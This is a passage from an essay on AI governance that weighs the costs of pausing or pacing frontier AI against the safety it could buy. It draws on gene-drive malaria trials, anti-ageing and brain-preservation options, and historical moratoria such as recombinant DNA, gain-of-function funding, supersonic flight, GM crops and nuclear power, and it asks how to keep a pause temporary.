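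*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) rejects a full pause as neither feasible nor desirable and outlines a law instead. Under one of its rules, companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. The rule wouldn't stop biologists from using the model straight away. It would distinguish between uses of the same model, as inspectors do with uranium, and is probably easier to apply than a ban on general AI.

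The rule would still delay any cures that depend on later models. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland's (2026) reply for the AI Futures Project, estimates how much difference Amodei's proposals would make. The estimates are medians from very wide ranges.

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
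| 60 to 90 days' wait for every improved model, as Amodei proposes by law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait, which Anthropic is trying voluntarily, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

If the longer waiting period delayed AI's cures by 3.5 to 5 months, roughly 7 to 10 million people would die as a result, at the earlier example's rate of 23 million a year. That is about 0.1 percent of the people alive. On a simple count of lives, the rule would be worth having if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

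Lifland welcomed the waiting period but thought it far too short. He expects making the risk very small to take many years, and he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible while it negotiates a slowdown with China. Delaying the same cures by ten years would cause 230 million deaths, nearly 3 percent of the people alive. If the risk is anywhere near the 75 percent that Gan took from Lifland's group, a ten-year slowdown could easily reduce it enough to justify those deaths, but if the risk is only 5 percent, the slowdown would have to remove more than half of it.

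In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks the stakes of regulating AI too much are "minuscule" compared with those of regulating it too little. She may be right that the stakes of regulating too little are larger, but 23 million deaths a year would still be a large loss.

Others oppose pacing. President Trump warned that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026). The head of the IT company Cognizant wrote a Time opinion piece titled *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (Kumar, 2026).

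The forum post *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* makes the argument from cures most directly. It holds that an AI disaster could kill everyone alive without ending the prospect of a vast future, so the astronomical numbers in Bostrom's work don't apply. On this view, people should weigh the risk to eight billion lives against the billions that AI could save or improve. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that pacing is wrong, because the calculation above counts only people now alive and still favours a short slowdown if that makes AI even slightly safer.

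The argument about China also partly weakens the argument about cures. If Chinese companies kept going at full speed, patients would lose less from an American slowdown, because the cures could come from China. If China slowed down too, the United States wouldn't fall behind.

Others objected to the people proposing the slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that every part of his September plan would benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf also expects evaluators who work inside AI companies to lose their independence unless the government requires and enforces the arrangement. This is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to set the pace, but not for going faster.

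Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, suggests that a slower start could bring the benefits sooner: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The history of gene therapy offers some support. After Jesse Gelsinger died in a trial in 1999, regulators suspended other trials, investors left, and the field took years to recover. A serious accident with medical AI might delay cures for longer than any waiting period Amodei has proposed.

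### Gene drives against malaria

Some treatments are hard to introduce in stages because they spread by themselves. Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, most of them African children under five, according to the World Health Organization. A gene drive could prevent many such deaths by spreading a harmful gene through the mosquitoes that carry the disease.

Normally a mosquito passes any one altered gene to about half of its offspring, so a rare gene stays rare. A gene drive includes instructions for CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. In the cells that produce eggs and sperm, the drive cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it. Nearly all the offspring then inherit the drive. If a share c of mosquitoes carry a perfect drive and they mate at random, the share without it after n generations is

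(1 − c)^(2ⁿ).

If one mosquito in 1,000 carries the gene drive at first, 64 percent carry it after ten generations and 98 percent after twelve. Twelve generations take about a year in a warm climate. A real drive would spread more slowly because it harms some of its carriers. In 2018 Kyros Kyrou and colleagues tested a drive that makes females sterile if they inherit it from both parents. It spread to every mosquito in their cages within 7 to 11 generations, and the populations collapsed.

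This makes a small trial almost impossible. Releasing a hundred mosquitoes instead of ten thousand mainly delays the spread by a few generations. Mosquitoes cross borders, and the wind can carry some a long way. Scientists might release a second drive to overwrite a faulty one, but nobody has tried that in the wild.

Target Malaria, a research group that hopes to use gene drives in Africa, began with modified mosquitoes that can't spread their genes indefinitely. It started work in Burkina Faso in 2012 and released several thousand sterile males there in 2019. In August 2025 it released another strain, also without a gene drive, and the government suspended the project within two weeks. By then the group had spent thirteen years preparing in the country and had not released any gene-drive mosquitoes.

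Limited gene drives could allow a real trial in one district. In a "daisy-chain" drive, scientists split the drive into links, such as A, B and C. C makes B spread, and B makes A spread. Nothing makes C spread, so it gradually disappears, then B does, and A stops spreading. A community could agree to such a trial without deciding for the whole continent. But scientists would need years to develop and test these drives, and using them across Africa would require far more mosquitoes and repeated releases.

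Suppose local trials and negotiations take five years, and the gene drive would eventually prevent half of all malaria deaths. If malaria deaths would otherwise stay at their present level, the delay would lead to about 1.5 million deaths, though wider use of nets and vaccines would reduce this number. If a hasty release made people so angry that governments banned the technology for twenty years, the ban would lead to about 6 million deaths. By this count, the five-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such a ban by more than 25 percentage points.

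A few more safety reports seem unlikely to achieve that, but agreement from the countries the drive would reach might. The suspension in Burkina Faso shows that a government can stop even a project that has spent years seeking local consent. A government might be much more hostile to a drive that arrived from a neighbouring country without permission.

### Making the wait less costly

When people can't have an urgent benefit early, they may still be able to reduce what they lose by waiting, for example with a therapy that slows ageing. The next table uses Bostrom's simpler timing model to show how much longer people should then wait, if the launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year.

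| Yearly risk of dying before the launch | Acceptable launch risk | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, Bostrom's figure | 19% | 8 months |
| 1.25% | 10% | 6.6 years |
| 0.25% | 1.7% | 24 years |

In the last row, only about 6 percent of people would die during the 24 years.

In Bostrom's fuller models the effect is smaller. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the best pause would be only moderately longer even if the yearly risk of dying fell to what it would be after a successful launch. This is because most of the safety gains in these models come early in the pause, and people are impatient for the better life that superintelligence would bring. At a discount rate of 1.5 percent they would wait longer, especially if the risk was still high. But Bostrom thinks launching eventually could still be best even if nobody died.

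No drug has yet been shown to slow human ageing substantially. Rapamycin, which doctors use to prevent rejection of transplanted organs, is among the best candidates. In a 2009 experiment, mice that began taking it late in life lived about 9 to 14 percent longer, judged by the age at which 90 percent had died. But results in mice are a poor guide to human lifespan, and a trial that waited for people to die of old age would take decades.

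Slower ageing would itself be a large social change, with longer careers and perhaps older rulers, but it would come slowly. Even if a therapy stopped ageing completely tomorrow, nobody could reach 150 for about thirty years, so people would have time to change pensions, inheritance and term limits. People who favour gradual change therefore have much less reason to fear slower ageing than a superintelligence that changes everything at once.

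Brain preservation might help people who die before life-saving treatments arrive. Future technology would have to repair the preserved brain or recreate the mind on a computer, so the brain's structure must stay intact until then. In 2015 Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy described a method that stabilizes the brain with chemicals and then cools it to a glass-like state. Electron microscope images of rabbit and pig brains showed that the connections between cells had survived well, and the method won prizes from the Brain Preservation Foundation in 2016 and 2018.

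Those images don't show that a person could survive the process. The chemicals kill the brain by any current medical standard, and nobody has revived a mammal or recovered a memory from a brain preserved this way. Preservation must begin very soon after the heart stops, or before, because cells start to break down without oxygen. Some people would regard a mind recreated on a computer as only a copy of the person who died.

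Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists for a 2025 paper. The median respondent saw about a 40 percent chance that a well-preserved brain keeps enough structure for someone to recover memories from it. If everyone had a 40 percent chance of revival after a successful launch, the best wait in Bostrom's simpler model would rise from eight months to a little over five years. But revival would also require somebody to store the brain safely for decades, learn how to revive it and choose to do so. If those steps reduced the overall chance to 10 percent, the best wait would be about a year and a half.

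## Do temporary slowdowns stay temporary?

Less harmful ways of waiting help only if the wait ends, because a permanent delay loses everything the change would have brought. A delay of a few years loses very little on the cosmic scale.

Even a modest chance of getting stuck can outweigh the benefit of a pause. Suppose launching superintelligence now has an 80 percent chance of going well, and a pause would raise that to 90 percent. Let q be the chance that the pause never ends, and treat never launching as worth nothing compared with a successful launch. Leaving aside deaths during the pause, people should pause if

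(1 − q) × 0.9 > 0.8,

which holds for any q below 11 percent. If the pause raised the chance of success only to 81 percent, the limit would be about 1 percent. For people now alive, Bostrom's simpler timing model gives a limit of 24 percent when the launch risk starts at 50 percent. When it starts at 20 percent the limit is below 0.1 percent, because even the best pause then adds less than a year of life.

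Whether a halt counts as permanent also depends on whom we consider. A century-long ban puts about one galaxy in 50 million out of reach, but nearly everyone alive when it begins will die before it ends.

### How a pause could harden

Bostrom compares a planned launch to a swim in cold water. Someone who has decided to swim may stand at the edge and keep putting it off. Ordinary discounting could explain this only with a discount rate of about 50 percent a minute. People may likewise postpone a launch when its date arrives, then postpone it again at the next date. If each postponement lasts five years, the extra wait averages five years when the chance of postponing is 50 percent at every date, and 45 years when it is 90 percent.

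Decision-makers who are never very old or very sick might also keep postponing, even if they have no weakness of will. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but he worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

Stigma could also prolong a pause. Bostrom thinks a moratorium that officials adopt on technical grounds is less likely to become permanent than one that follows a mass campaign against the idea of superintelligence. During a pause, investors put their money elsewhere, and experienced staff retire or change fields. A body set up to enforce the pause acquires employees and a budget that depend on the pause continuing.

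### Five cases

| What stopped | Start | Stated aim | End | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 | Assess the hazards and agree on precautions | February 1975 to June 1976 | A scientific conference, then federal guidelines |
| US funding for some gain-of-function research | October 2014 | Reassess the risks and write rules for review | December 2017 | A new review framework |
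| Civil supersonic flight over US land | April 1973 | Protect people from sonic booms | President ordered repeal in June 2025 | Quieter designs and a change of policy |
| EU approvals of genetically modified crops | Last approvals in 1998, open halt from June 1999 | Wait for rules on labelling and tracing | May 2004 for imports | New rules, under pressure from a trade complaint |
| New US nuclear reactors | Mid-1970s | None, as there was no general ban | New construction licences in 2012 | Federal subsidies and a new licensing process |

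Recombinant DNA combines genes from different species. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other scientists asked colleagues to stop some experiments with it until an international conference could assess them. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, some scientists protested but everyone complied. The request covered only two types of experiment, including giving bacteria new genes for antibiotic resistance, according to *Trust in Science*, an article comparing the episode with the debate over editing human embryos. The conference, held at Asilomar in California, recommended resuming the experiments under strict safeguards.

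The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had set up a committee to oversee the work in October 1974. The NIH director proposed closing the committee in 1996, according to a timeline in the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014), but it survived with a smaller role. The committee outlived the pause by decades but didn't prolong it, and moved on to reviewing gene therapy.

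The gain-of-function funding pause covered experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017) reports that the government had made a new review framework a condition for resuming funding. The NIH announced the end of the pause on the day the framework appeared, in its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). Some laboratories planned to restart their experiments, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*.

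But in 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to pause dangerous gain-of-function research again. WBAP's *Trump Locks In Federal Funding Ban On Dangerous Gain-Of-Function Research* (2026) reported that the government turned this pause into a funding ban in late July 2026. The ban covers seven kinds of experiment on any pathogen. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 have not resumed. About half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter oversight, thinks the wording is so vague that the ban could prove either too lax or too strict.

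The supersonic rule lasted over fifty years, partly because it limited speed instead of noise. Manufacturers couldn't have sold even a quiet supersonic airliner for routes across America, so they had less reason to build one, and regulators had no quiet airliner on which to base a noise limit that might have replaced the ban. But supersonic travel might have remained a luxury even without the ban. Concorde could fly supersonically over the oceans, yet airlines put only 14 into service because it burned so much fuel. The 2025 order also called for noise standards, but repeal alone won't bring the flights back, since no manufacturer yet has a supersonic airliner ready for service.

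Europe's halt on approving genetically modified crops ended once the new rules were in place, but European farmers still grow only one such crop commercially, a type of maize that regulators approved in 1998. Governments often failed to muster enough votes either to approve or to reject a new crop. Since 2015 they have also been able to ban cultivation in their own territory even when the EU allows it, and more than half of them have done so.

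Nuclear power shows that a technology can stall without a ban. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the US regulator stopped issuing operating licences for only about a year. But utilities had already been cancelling reactors because electricity demand was growing more slowly and borrowing had become expensive, and they ordered no new ones for about thirty years.

The long gap also eroded skills. France began building the Flamanville 3 reactor in 2007, sixteen years after starting the one before it, and connected it to the grid in 2024, twelve years late. A 2019 report for its owner attributed the delays partly to lost expertise. Japan's reactors, whose shutdown led to deaths from cold, have also been slow to come back. Fewer than half of the usable ones had restarted by the end of 2025.

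### Why some pauses ended sooner

The two short pauses were narrow, and their organisers had a definite next step in mind. Scientists who had stopped their experiments still had laboratories and colleagues, and still strongly wanted to continue. Some also expected to make money. Stanford University applied for a patent on recombinant DNA methods in November 1974, during the moratorium.

Support for ending the long halts was weaker. Travellers could take an ordinary jet, farmers could plant ordinary maize, and utilities could burn coal or gas. Few people knew what benefits they were missing. The default also mattered, because the supersonic ban continued unless officials acted to end it, and a deadlocked vote in Europe left a crop unapproved.

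An AI pause would have features of both groups. Companies and researchers would press hard to resume, and patients waiting for cures might join them. But many voters dislike AI, and showing that a superintelligence is safe would be much harder than writing a review framework.

Five cases can't establish how often pauses become permanent, especially when people choose them knowing how they turned out. Short bans are also easier to forget than long ones. In 2003, for example, the FDA halted certain gene-therapy trials that used blood stem cells, then eased the restrictions within the year. Whether a pause counts as temporary also depends on when one looks. In 2020, gain-of-function research would have been a clear example of a pause that ended. And a long halt can be justified, for instance if it spares people living under flight paths from noise.

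### Would an AI pause ever end?

Katja Grace considers over-regulation the much smaller danger, and she thinks an AI pause is unlikely to last extremely long. She compares people who fear a permanent halt to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people won't forget about it. She suspects that her opponents trust their own generation to decide well but expect later ones to decide badly, though she says she may be missing something.

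*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, argues by contrast that AI progress comes from cheaper computing and rising investment, and that a pause would threaten the investment. Computing gets cheaper over the long run whatever AI companies do, but investment depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. A pause would therefore probably scare investors away and bring on an "AI winter", a long period of little funding. The post considers never building superintelligence worse than even a moderate existential risk.

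AI went through such winters when funders lost interest in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, and the field recovered after a decade or two. By wolajacy's own account, computing would also keep getting cheaper during a new winter. If its price halves every two and a half years, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $60 million in ten years, and a much smaller group of investors could restart the work. Lost momentum might well turn a two-year pause into a fifteen-year one, but it is a poor reason to expect a permanent one.

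Bostrom worries about cheap computing for a different reason. If hardware and algorithms improve throughout a pause, AI may leap forward when the pause ends, which could be more dangerous than steady progress. In the extreme case, a pause could last until people can build dangerous systems on consumer machines that no government can control. A permanent halt and an explosive restart are both possible. Cheap hardware makes a restart more likely and a permanent halt less likely, while lasting control over the supply of chips would do the reverse.

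Grace is therefore probably right if "extremely long" means centuries. But a much shorter ban could still last for the rest of an old person's life. If a ban had a 5 percent chance of ending each year, it would have less than a 1 percent chance of surviving a century, yet it would last 20 years on average, which is longer than most 80-year-olds will live.

Recent events give more reason to expect that a pause will never properly start. No AI laboratory stopped for the six months that the 2023 open letter requested. In late September 2026, about two weeks after Amodei called for pacing, rahulxyz (2026) complained in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* that the companies had already released stronger models. The clearest halt so far came in June, when the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together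 Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. It stopped sales but not research, and it was too brief to drive away investors or staff.

### Keeping a pause finite

A pause is least likely to become permanent when a leading developer takes it alone. Such a pause ends when a rival catches up, and Bostrom notes that it requires no enforcement agency. But leads in AI are now only months long, so it may end well before the developer has solved the safety problem. A global ban could last as long as necessary, but it could also last much longer, because AI development would not continue anywhere else. Three kinds of rule might limit that danger.

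**Expiry dates.** A law with an expiry date ends if legislators can't agree to renew it, whereas an open-ended ban continues until they agree to repeal it. The US ban on many semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, lapsed in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. But legislators can keep renewing a law. Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops in 2005, and parliament had extended it four times by 2021. A fixed date also isn't tied to the danger, which may be as great when the law expires as when it began. AI companies that know the date can stockpile chips and prepare enormous training runs to start as soon as the law expires.

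Setting a condition for resuming ties the end of a pause to its purpose, but people have to be able to meet the condition. The government could end the 2014 funding pause by finishing a document. In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a proven way to permanently dispose of their most radioactive waste. It still hadn't done so in 2025, so the ban remained. Bostrom accepts that letting AI proceed once it meets safety standards may be better in theory than an outright ban, but doubts that anyone could specify the standards precisely enough. A requirement for mathematical proof that a superintelligence is safe might go unmet for decades, as California's condition has, while a requirement for a completed checklist might let a dangerous system through.

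Regular reviews can help keep a slowdown temporary if reviewers get new evidence and have the power to act on it. The 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA allowed for amendments, and within a few years experience showed that the dangers were minimal. Reviewers could learn this because experiments continued under safeguards. If a pause stops all the relevant research, later reviews will have little new evidence to consider. Reviewers may also lack the power to act on what they find. When the International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to pause commercial whaling, it promised a full assessment by 1990. The pause is still in force, partly because lifting it takes a three-quarters majority.

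Combining the rules would remove some of these weaknesses. A pause on the largest training runs could expire after two years unless a large majority voted to extend it. Researchers would keep testing existing models during the pause and publish results before each vote. These rules would make it hard to prolong a pause out of habit, but they would also let a minority of governments end one that was still needed, perhaps because they expected their own companies to win the race that followed.
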